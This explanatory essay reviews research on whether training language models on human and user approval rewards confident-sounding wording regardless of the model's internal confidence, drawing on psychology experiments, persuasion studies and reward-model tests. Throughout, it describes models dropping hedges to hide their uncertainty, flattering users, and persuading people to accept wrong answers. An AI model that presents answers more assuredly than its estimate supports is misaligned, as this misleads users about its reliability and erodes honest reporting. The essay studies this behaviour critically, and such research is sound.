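# Does Training on User Approval Teach AI Models to Sound More Confident Than They Are?

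## The argument and the terms it uses

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in ordinary prose, which also gives an impression of how sure the answer is. The companies that build these models train them partly on human approval. People compare answers, or click on the ones they like, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more common. This has raised a worry about tone, because people tend to treat a more confident adviser as more likely to be right, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. If approval follows the same habit, a model could get more approval by sounding sure, however likely it is to be right.

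### One answer, two wordings

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of asking a model for the capital of Mauritania, which few people know offhand. The model might reply "It's Nouakchott" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." Both replies are correct and differ only in wording.

The first reply has an *assertive style*, meaning it presents the answer as settled. A marker of certainty such as "definitely" would make it more emphatic, but a reply can be assertive without one. The second reply contains two *hedges*, words or phrases that mark doubt. Linguists often call hedges "weakeners" and markers of certainty "strengtheners".

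*Expressed confidence* is how certain an answer sounds from its wording. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) formalize this as "decisiveness", which they define as the probability a reader would assign to a claim, judging only from the response. Each claim has its own level of decisiveness, so a single reply can contain several levels. In their example, a reply states without hedging that Barack Obama is an American politician, then uses "I think" and "I'm not sure" when saying he was born in 1961.

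On this definition, a plain statement already counts as confident, because a reader who sees only "It's Nouakchott" sees nothing in the wording to lower the probability. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers say only what they believe and have evidence for, so a speaker who leaves out "maybe" implies that it wasn't needed. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, makes a similar point that an assertion presents the speaker as someone in a position to know. A model can therefore overstate its confidence just by leaving out a hedge, and counting words like "definitely" and "certainly" would miss much of the problem.

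A hedge such as "probably" can suggest quite different odds to different readers. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, therefore asked annotators for a lower and an upper bound on the probability each phrase conveys, and fitted a distribution of probabilities to the replies. Earlier work had often assigned each phrase a single number.

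### What stands behind the wording

*Internal confidence* is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Words like "estimate" and "knows" refer here to regularities in the model's output and need not imply that it has a mind. Researchers measure these regularities in three main ways.

Researchers can measure a model's internal confidence in three ways. The first is to read token probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text (a token), so on a multiple-choice question a researcher can look up the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to one. This requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial developers withhold. The second is to ask the same question many times. Yona, Aharoni and Geva drew 20 further answers to each question and counted how many contradicted the original. If the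 original answer was Nouakchott and 8 of the 20 named a different city, internal confidence in Nouakchott would be 60%. The third is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of "true". A number in the reply ("I'm 90% sure") is part of the wording, so it counts as expressed confidence.

*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. A perfectly calibrated model can still give confidence scores that don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example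 of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time.

Good internal calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's wording will reflect its confidence. DeVilling imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% internal confidence and gets exactly 35 of them right, but words every reply as "The answer is X." Its internal confidence matches its accuracy, yet a user who relies on the wording will be wrong three times in ten without any warning.

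What has gone wrong there is a mismatch between expressed and internal confidence, and the 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues scores it directly. For a reply that makes one claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |expressed confidence − internal confidence|.

Suppose a model's internal confidence that the answer is Nouakchott is 60%, and readers take "It's Nouakchott" to mean 95%. The score is 0.65. A hedge that readers take to mean 60% would score 1. Needless hedging also lowers the score, because a model that writes "maybe" when its internal confidence is 99% understates its confidence.

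Across many questions, the mismatch can take two forms. A model might exaggerate, always sounding, say, ten percentage points more confident than it internally is. A user who learned this habit could correct for it. Or the model's wording might stop varying with its internal confidence, so that a 55% guess and a 99% certainty are worded the same way. Users couldn't correct for that, because the wording would no longer indicate how confident the model is. *Decoupling* is the weakening or loss of this link between expressed and internal confidence. A model that hedged every answer would lose the link as completely as one that never hedged.

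### How approval becomes reward

Approval enters training mainly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The developer starts with a model already trained on a vast body of text and, usually, on example replies. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the rest of the process into three steps.

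1. Collect human feedback. Typically a paid rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one.
2. Fit a *reward model* to those judgements. This is a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a score.
3. Train the original model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

The second step rests on a simple formula, which Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, give in their account of training social chatbots at Meta. If the reward model gives reply A the score r(A) and reply B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

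σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two replies have equal scores, a rater is predicted to be equally likely to choose either one, and a reply that leads by two points has about an 88% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' actual choices. In the third step, the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgement. With enough training against it, the model will learn to write replies that score well for bad reasons.

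If raters pick the unhedged Nouakchott reply more often than the hedged one, the reward model learns to score it higher, and the third step makes unhedged replies more common. No one decides that the model should hide its doubts. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that RLHF adjusts a model at the level of whole responses, so a single score covers both the city and the tone.

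Users, as well as paid raters, supply such judgements. An *approval signal* is anything from users or raters that a developer turns into reward, and a live product produces many, including thumbs-up clicks, continued chatting and purchases. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model at Meta from the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they over-represented messages with hearts in a set of a million examples and trained a classifier on it to predict the chance that a message would get one. They used that prediction as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards for an update of GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

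Developers differ in how far they replace raters with users. Nie and colleagues tried several live signals, including whether the user writes back within ten minutes, but found them noisy and kept trained annotators as the main source of reward. At Cursor, which makes a tool for writing software, customers do the raters' work, mostly without knowing it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company gives customers a version of its coding model, converts their responses into reward, retrains the model, and can release the next version in about five hours.

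### The four premises

Casper and colleagues briefly raised the concern in 2023 that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this can draw more positive feedback from people. DeVilling devotes an essay to this concern, arguing that confident fabrication follows from the structure of RLHF. The full argument has four premises.

1. With the content fixed, assertive style raises acceptance.
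2. The reward rises with acceptance.
3. Training can change a model's wording without changing what the model knows.
4. Nothing else in the reward charges enough for confident errors.

Therefore training makes the wording assertive, whatever the model's internal confidence.

*Acceptance* in the first premise means that a user believes an answer, chooses it or acts on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between trust, which is a state of mind, and reliance, which is something a person does. The premise includes the phrase "with the content fixed" because users might accept confident answers more often simply because those answers are more often right, and then preferring them would be sensible. The premise concerns only the extra acceptance that results from wording.

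The second premise, which connects users to the training algorithm, can fail. A user may believe an answer without rating it. A careful rater with time to check the facts may mark down a reply that an ordinary user would have believed. But a dislike of hedges, for which Zhou and colleagues report evidence among raters, would be enough to push training toward confident-sounding answers, even if nobody enjoyed bluster.

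Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style. He also sets out what he calls the elicitation theory, according to which the later stages of training mostly draw out abilities that the model acquired from its original text. A strong version of this theory would establish the argument's third premise, but Lambert thinks the strong version holds only for light training. Developers now use far more computing power for reinforcement learning than they did, much of it on problems with checkable answers, and he rejects the idea that such training has only superficial effects. This doesn't undermine the argument, which requires only that a model's wording can change while its knowledge stays the same, even if some training runs change its knowledge too.

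The remaining term is the penalty for confident errors, and here DeVilling overstates his case. He describes RLHF as "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", which would mean that a model gains nothing by being right. But correctness is the first item OpenAI lists among the things it considers when setting rewards. Truth therefore carries some reward at at least one large developer, and the open questions are how much and in what form. Suppose a reward gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. It encourages the model to be right, but "It's Nouadhibou" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouadhibou" both earn zero because Nouadhibou is the wrong Mauritanian city, so the reward doesn't discourage the assertive version. To do that, it has to penalize a wrong answer more when it is stated flatly than when it is hedged, and the difference has to outweigh what the flat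 wording gains in acceptance.

The argument is only about training. An *operator*, meaning a company or person who deploys a developer's model in a product and sets its instructions, can also make the model sound more confident by telling it to, but explaining that doesn't require the argument's four premises.

### Flattery and honest overconfidence

Two other failings are easy to confuse with overstated confidence. One is flattery, which researchers usually call sycophancy and which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Training on approval can reward it too. OpenAI thought that its thumbs-up data had probably contributed to a burst of it in April 2025, when an update to GPT‑4o began validating users' doubts and urging impulsive actions. Both Casper and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues list flattery separately from confident tone, and the Mauritania question shows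 why. Suppose the user says the capital is surely Nouadhibou. A flattering model drops its answer of Nouakchott and agrees, perhaps timidly: "You could well be right." Overstated confidence can occur even when the user has expressed no opinion. The model gives the answer it would have given anyway and leaves out its doubt. Researchers can therefore separate the two by varying what the user claims to believe and checking whether the answer changes.

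Honest overconfidence is an error in a model's internal estimate of how likely it is to be right. For example, a model might have an internal confidence of 95% on a set of questions that it answers correctly only 60% of the time. If it answers them without hedging, its wording accurately reflects that confidence, but the confidence is too high. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge will fix them. If the model's internal confidence were 60% on the same questions, the same wording would misrepresent it, and a hedge would fix the problem without the model learning anything new.

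Users can't tell these two cases apart, because they see the same sentence and the same error rate in both. Distinguishing them requires measuring the model's internal confidence. Both can also happen at once, because training for approval could inflate the internal estimate along with the tone. To the extent that it did, the model would be mistaken about its own reliability, and rewarding it for reporting its internal confidence faithfully would no longer be enough to protect the user.

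## Whether confident wording makes people accept answers, and for how long

The argument's first premise is that people accept an answer more readily when it is worded assertively, even if nothing else about it changes. Psychologists tested a version of this with human advisers well before chatbots existed. Their results suggest that confident advisers are more persuasive, but that the effect depends heavily on whether people find out how often the adviser is wrong.

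### Confident human advisers

Price and Stone named the confidence heuristic in 2004. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes Price and Stone's experiment, in which participants judged two advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. The advisers always agreed on whether each stock was more likely to rise or fall, but one gave estimates that were 15 percentage points more extreme, such as 80% instead of 65%. Participants preferred the more extreme adviser, even though they could see how the stocks had done.

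By contrast, in 2007 and 2008 Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge eyewitnesses in made-up cases and found that an error hurt a confident witness's credibility far more than a hesitant one's. Under the *calibration hypothesis* they proposed, people assume that an adviser's confidence matches the adviser's accuracy until they get evidence that it doesn't.

Both accounts predict that a confident adviser will do better as long as nobody can check the advice, but they differ on what happens once people discover errors.

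Real advisers' confidence often goes with their accuracy, so Sah and colleagues invented advisers whose confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Participants, nearly all of them students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs showing only the head and shoulders. For each photograph, they divided 100% probability among fourteen ten-pound ranges, read one line of advice, and could then revise their estimate. For example, the adviser might be 65% confident that the person weighed between 90 and 99 pounds. The experimenters said that the adviser had seen a full-body picture, so participants had a reason to listen. Good estimates earned lottery tickets toward $100 prizes.

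Each participant had one of four advisers. The adviser was either right about the first five photographs or wrong about all five by twenty to forty pounds, and averaged either 95% or 30% confidence.

The researchers measured acceptance in two ways. Participants rated the adviser on six statements, such as "I trusted my advisor", which gave a credibility score. The researchers also calculated the adviser's influence, meaning how far a participant moved toward the advice as a fraction of the gap between the first guess and the advice. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has moved 15 of the 20 pounds, an influence of 0.75.

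In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. They rated confident advisers slightly more credible than hesitant ones when the advisers were accurate (4.00 against 3.67), but less credible when they were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84), as the calibration hypothesis predicts. Accurate advisers had more influence than inaccurate ones (0.84 against 0.54), but confidence had no detectable effect on influence, so the penalty for being confidently wrong appeared only in the ratings.

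The second study, with 377 people, varied the feedback. One group again learned for free how the adviser had done, and another learned nothing. A third group could buy this information for individual photographs. It cost one lottery ticket per photograph, and each photograph could earn at most two. The table gives the advisers' average influence in each group. The last column gives the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if confidence made no difference.

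| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Influence, 95% confident | Influence, 30% confident | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.011 |

When feedback was free, advisers who were confident but wrong again lost credibility. Confidence again had no clear effect on influence, although with only 120 people in that group, the study could have missed a small advantage. Without feedback, participants couldn't tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones and had only confidence to judge them by, so they moved almost all the way to the confident advisers' estimates.

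The group that had to buy feedback was in the situation closest to ordinary life, where checking an answer takes time. Only 44% of them ever bought any. People with a confident adviser bought it 0.63 times on average over the five photographs, against 1.58 times for people with a hesitant one. Among those who never bought feedback, confident advisers had twice the influence of hesitant ones (0.83 against 0.42), while among buyers there was no difference. Buyers may have differed from the others in other ways, since they chose to buy. But the experimenters assigned the advisers at random, so the difference in purchases reflects the advisers' confidence. When a bad adviser sounds confident, people therefore follow the advice more closely and are less likely to discover that they shouldn't.

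These advisers stated percentages rather than words, and the gap between 95% and 30% was very wide. Sah and colleagues think a smaller gap may explain why Price and Stone's participants kept preferring the extreme adviser despite feedback. An extra 15 percentage points may be too little to notice. Both advisers also favored the correct outcome on 18 of the 24 stocks, so anyone comparing them stock by stock would have seen that the extreme adviser's estimate was closer three times out of four. Overconfident advisers may lose credibility only when their overconfidence is flagrant and their errors are visible.

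### Changing only the wording of an AI answer

Experiments on AI answers can test the premise more directly by keeping an answer's content fixed and changing how sure it sounds. The clearest result comes from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), in which people decided whether to accept messages from an AI partner, some of which were wrong. Without hedges, people accepted 59% of the wrong messages. When the researchers hedged only the wrong messages, acceptance of those fell to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones barely changed.

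No real system can identify exactly which of its answers are wrong, so the researchers also tested a version in which the AI partner hedged according to its own uncertainty. That left some errors without a hedge, and people accepted those more often than before (62% against 56%). The difference is small, but a plausible explanation is that users who see some answers hedged may assume the rest are safe.

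Leaving out hedges seems to persuade people more than adding words of certainty does. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 American adults to mark on a slider how likely a claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, before and after reading an AI answer. The answers were hedged ("I'm not sure"), definitive ("undoubtedly"), or plain, with neither kind of phrase. Each wording came in a brief version and a detailed one with more facts, figures and citations. Detailed answers in plain wording changed beliefs most. Definitive wording also moved people toward the AI's position, but it was less effective at getting them to change sides.

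Plain wording counts as assertive, so the experiment supports the premise only for plain answers compared with hedged ones. It gives no reason to think that a model would gain more by adding "undoubtedly". Wu and colleagues also noticed that the language model they used to write the answers left out hedges by default.

Hedged answers may persuade people less partly because some people misunderstand them. Participants moved away from the AI's position in 19% of cases, and more often after hedged answers. Some had misread which side the AI was on. When the researchers counted only moves away from the side participants thought the AI had taken, the figure fell to 12%.

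Confident wording can also discourage people from looking closely. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and description of a social situation, an AI verdict on whether it was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers had planted errors in the reasoning in many cases. They also varied the tone of the reasoning, using words such as "might" for hedged, "likely" for neutral and "definitely" for confident. Compared with the neutral tone, the confident tone cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39%. If half of readers would report an error with the neutral tone, about 38% would do so with the confident tone. Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system stayed about the same.

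This is evidence against a simple version of the premise, since agreeing with a verdict is a form of acceptance. But the questions were moral, so readers had their own views and may not have needed the AI's help to reach a verdict. The effect on scrutiny fits the weight-guessing experiment, where people with confident advisers bought less feedback. If readers couldn't judge a question for themselves, missing an error in the reasoning would be more likely to lead them to accept a wrong answer.

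Hedging can raise people's opinion of a system. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which people reported more trust and satisfaction, and did better at their task, when an AI expressed uncertainty appropriately than when it was overconfident. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, and Zhou and colleagues, who found that such phrases lead users to check for themselves. These results are compatible, because a user might think better of an assistant for admitting doubt and still not act on the doubtful answer. Rewarding satisfaction could therefore encourage the same hedges that rewarding acceptance would train away.

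### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot, unlike a single message, can also respond to a user's doubts. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) studied a model's attempts to persuade people in a live chat. They recruited 1,242 Americans, of whom 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some questions tested general knowledge, some asked for a forecast, and others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or *The Ballet of the Swan*.

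About a fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest discussed each question with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that the advice might or might not be helpful. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned bonuses of twice the basic fee.

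When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 persuaded quiz takers to choose wrong answers more often than the first study's human persuaders did (35% against 28%), but DeepSeek had no clear lead across all questions.

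People working alone answered 70% of the questions correctly. Claude argued for the truth half the time and for a falsehood the other half. People who talked to it got 82% right in the first case and 55% in the second, for an average slightly below that of people working alone. Talking to Claude still left people more confident in their answers, at 79% on average compared with 66.5% for those working alone.

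These figures don't show that confident wording was responsible. Claude wrote about five times as many words as the human persuaders, with longer sentences and harder vocabulary, and a message full of factual claims may persuade because of those claims alone. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a mediation analysis. For each feature of the messages, they estimated how much more Claude used it than people did and how strongly it predicted compliance, then multiplied the two. The clearest result was for "maximizers", words such as "completely", "absolutely" and "totally", which accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's nearly eight-point lead. Claude also hedged less than the human persuaders, but hedging didn't predict compliance.

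The result for hedges seems to conflict with the experiments on single messages, but counting words is a poor way to measure doubt. The researchers' list of hedges includes "about", "around" and "would", which often express no doubt. Their list of eight maximizers leaves out "definitely", which appears repeatedly in the sample chats they print. A word count also misses plain statements such as "It's New Zealand".

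Nobody assigned the maximizers at random, either. A persuader might write "absolutely" because the quiz taker has just agreed. Maximizers might also accompany some other persuasive feature of Claude's style. DeepSeek used them more often than Claude did but was less persuasive. The experiment by Wu and colleagues deserves more weight on whether emphasis helps, because they varied the wording themselves. They found that definitive phrases worked no better than plain ones.

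### How long the effect lasts

Claude's advantage shrank during the quiz. On the first question, compliance was about 13 points higher with Claude than with a human persuader. Compliance with Claude then fell by about one point per question, while compliance with human persuaders held steady. Quiz takers didn't learn the right answers until the study was over, so they could catch errors only from what they already knew.

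They seem to have done so. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude was arguing for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues also found that compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5% after a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

If the decline continued in a straight line, Claude's lead would disappear after about 13 questions. But Claude argued for the wrong answer on half the questions. Users of a model that was wrong on one question in twenty would have a tenth as many errors to catch, so that model's lead might last many times longer.

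In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of feedback by varying how often an assistant was right and whether people learned the answers. They didn't vary how confident the assistant sounded, so their experiments provide evidence about how long people keep accepting its answers but can't show how much of that acceptance comes from wording.

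Participants answered 30 difficult questions with two options each, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer in each conversation. The model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation was about a question the participant had felt unsure about, and the model always argued against their original answer.

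In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 95% of its users, and the one that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, participants got no feedback, and the two assistants persuaded 90% and 89%.

In a third experiment, with 420 people, the last question was instead the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant argued against that answer. With feedback, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 67% of participants to give up their correct answer, while the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded 48% and the reliable one 38%, a gap that chance could explain.

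Some participants in the third experiment got, instead of a conversation, a one-line hint that read "The correct answer is" followed by the answer. The wording was about as assertive as possible, but the hint persuaded only 17% of people, compared with 42% for a conversation. On questions where people already feel sure of themselves, then, flat assertion is much less persuasive than argument, even when the argument is wrong.

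Without feedback, the quiz takers studied by Liu and colleagues became more skeptical, but the participants studied by Jones and colleagues did not, probably because their questions were harder. People working alone on Liu and colleagues' quiz got 12 of the questions right more than 90% of the time, so many quiz takers would have recognized a false claim about *The Scream* at once. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people got right only about half the time. Their participants without feedback were still harder to persuade of false answers than of true ones in the early conversations, but they didn't take this as a reason to doubt the assistant on the next question.

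As in the weight-guessing study, participants' opinions of the assistant also didn't match their behavior. In the first experiment, they rated the assistant that had always been wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most of them still adopted its last answer. A developer could therefore draw different conclusions from ratings than from behavior.

A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. In the first conversation, before either had a track record, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and the human advisers persuaded 50%. A perfect record then added fairly little to the model's success. Jones and colleagues conclude that people trust AI advisers from the start and lose that trust when they see errors. Participants earned nothing for correct answers and had all five conversations in one sitting, so people with more at stake, or months of experience with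 a model, might behave differently.

Outside the laboratory, users can often get feedback if they make the effort. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could search the web or ask another AI system, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They still accepted wrong answers. Some always checked and others never did, depending mainly on existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself.

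Yazan and colleagues varied how warm the chatbot sounded, not how confident, so their experiment can't confirm that confident wording reduces checking. It does show that giving users the option to check isn't enough. Users who never check will usually miss an error unless they recognize it from their own knowledge.

### When the premise holds

The evidence that confident wording makes people accept answers is strongest for a single question that the user can't judge, when the truth comes late or takes effort to find. Chatbot users are often in this position because they ask about things they don't know. Someone who relies on a chatbot for tax advice may not discover a mistake for a year, and may never connect it with the advice. A programmer whose code fails within seconds learns of the mistake with almost no effort, and is much less likely to keep believing a confident wrong answer.

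The delay matters for training because a developer can reward only what it has measured. If a user clicks thumbs-up right after reading an answer that contains an error, the developer records approval before the user has had a chance to find the error. The user may discover it a week later and trust the model less, but the click stays in the data as approval. Longer-term signals, such as whether people keep using a product, could capture some of that lost trust, but only for errors that users eventually notice.

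## What raters, reward models and live users reward

The argument's second premise is that the reward rises with acceptance. A developer can't observe acceptance directly, so it trains on substitutes such as raters' choices, votes, reward-model scores and clicks. Confident wording doesn't affect all of these in the same way, and researchers have tested some much more carefully than others.

### Paid raters

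Raters who are trying to reward accuracy might still favor confident wording, because they may overlook errors in an answer that sounds sure. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this with five models, which wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some answers, the models had a hidden instruction to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and for others, to use a cautious and uncertain tone. One group of crowdworkers rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked specific kinds of error. The researchers also checked a sample of answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

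The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found. The gap was larger than usual for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. A developer who asks raters to mark down false answers will therefore penalize some cautious answers for their tone and miss some errors in assertive ones.

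A third group's ratings of assertiveness correlated strongly with ratings of quality (0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match). Good answers may simply come across as more assertive, so this doesn't show that raters like assertiveness for its own sake. But accuracy also had little weight in the overall ratings. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues estimated that refusing to answer lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did.

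Zhou and colleagues looked for the same bias in four datasets of compared texts that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Markers of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with markers of certainty. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with markers of certainty.

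These raters disliked hedges but showed no preference for words like "definitely". This matches the experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which plain answers persuaded people at least as well as emphatic ones. But the differences are small, and nobody held the content fixed. People and models often hedge because they are unsure, so the hedged texts may have contained more mistakes, which may be why raters rejected them.

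Zhou and colleagues also compared models before and after RLHF. They gave multiple-choice questions to models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and Meta's Llama 2 family, using prompts that asked for an expression of certainty. The base models, which had only learned to predict text, used more hedges than markers of certainty, as did a GPT-3 model trained further on example replies. The RLHF models used more markers of certainty than hedges.

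Raters' dislike of hedges could explain why hedges became rarer, but not why models would use more markers of certainty, which raters didn't favor either. The companies may have trained on data with different preferences, or the extra markers may have come from another part of the process.

### Votes between two models

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users type a prompt, read replies from two models and vote for the better reply. Developers use the votes to rank models and sometimes to train them. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 10,000 English-language comparisons from Chatbot Arena, collected in the summer of 2024. For each pair, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which reply showed more of each of 40 traits, such as verbosity or humor, or reported that the trait didn't distinguish them. The researchers then checked how often voters had chosen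 the reply with more of the trait.

They summarize the result in a single number:

strength = κ × relevance.

*Relevance* is the share of comparisons in which one reply clearly has more of the trait than the other. κ (kappa) measures how much more often than chance voters choose the reply with more of the trait. Random voting would pick that reply half the time, so κ here equals twice the rate at which voters choose it, minus one. κ is 1 if they always choose it, 0 if they choose it half the time, and −1 if they never do. Multiplying κ by relevance gives a low score to traits that rarely come up, even if they strongly predict the vote when they do.

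One reply made more confident statements than the other in 43% of comparisons (a relevance of 0.43), and in those cases voters chose the more confident reply about 62% of the time (a κ of 0.23). The resulting strength of 0.10 put confidence among the five traits that voters most encouraged, alongside structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11) and the use of examples (0.10). Acknowledging limitations or uncertainty was among the five most discouraged traits, with a strength of −0.05.

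Findeis and colleagues also ran the same analysis on PRISM, a collection of conversations about controversial topics with people from many backgrounds, and MultiPref, a collection of judgements from expert and non-expert annotators. The table shows the approximate share of votes that went to the reply with more of each trait, calculated from their κ values. It excludes comparisons where neither reply had more of the trait.

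| Reply that... | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more factually correct | 68% | 76% | 76% |
| makes more confident statements | 62% | 61% | 65% |
| acknowledges more limitations or uncertainty | 41% | 48% | 53% |

The more confident reply won more often in all three collections, but only Arena voters clearly penalized replies for admitting uncertainty. Even that penalty may not be entirely about hedging, because the trait also covers admitting limitations, such as when a chatbot says it can't look up today's news.

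Correctness predicted the vote better than confidence did, and Gemini often judged the same reply to be more confident, more correct, longer and better structured. Voters who cared only about correctness would therefore also seem to favor confidence. Nobody rewrote a reply to change only its tone, so strength measures a correlation and can't show that confident wording won any votes. Findeis and colleagues make the same point about their measure. A reward model trained on the votes could still learn to reward confident wording, whatever the voters' reasons.

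Confidence is also hard to judge. Two of the researchers labelled 101 comparisons by hand. When both thought one reply was more confident, they picked the same one only 67% of the time, compared with 89% for verbosity. AI judges also disagreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat as making less confident statements than GPT-4o (a strength of −0.12), while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it as making much more confident ones (0.44). Random labelling errors would make the link between confidence and votes look weaker than it is, but the link would look stronger than it is if Gemini sometimes mistook length or formatting for confidence.

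### Reward models

Reward models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can score the same answer in two wordings. Zhou and colleagues did this with OpenAssistant's reward model, using questions about capital cities and 30 phrases that language models often use, such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements with markers of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86.

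Under the formula that turns reward scores into predicted choices, a lead of 5.89 points means a rater would choose the plain statement over the hedged one about 99.7% of the time. In the data used to train the reward model, raters preferred plain text only slightly. The comparison is rough because short replies about capital cities differ from most of that data, but it suggests that a reward model can turn a small penalty for hedging into a large one.

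The reward model's scores also don't exactly match people's willingness to rely on an answer. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people chose to rely on an AI system's answer nearly 90% of the time, whether it was stated plainly or with a marker of certainty. When the answer was hedged, about 90% chose to look it up instead. This behavior fits the reward model's penalty for hedges, but not its large preference for plain statements over emphatic ones. A model trained on these scores would learn to state answers plainly and leave out words like "definitely".

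OpenAssistant's reward model dates from 2023. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested it again along with four newer ones, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better reply. They began by setting out how a reward model that can tell right answers from wrong ones should rank four replies. For the capital of Mauritania, the order from best to worst would be:

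1. "The answer is Nouakchott."
2. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Nouakchott."
3. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Nouadhibou."
4. "The answer is Nouadhibou."

A right answer should always rank above a wrong one. If the answer is right, the direct version should rank higher because it is more useful; if it is wrong, the hedged version should rank higher because it gives the user some warning. The ranking of wrong answers matters most for the argument, because a reward model that prefers the direct one rewards the language model for hiding its uncertainty when it is wrong.

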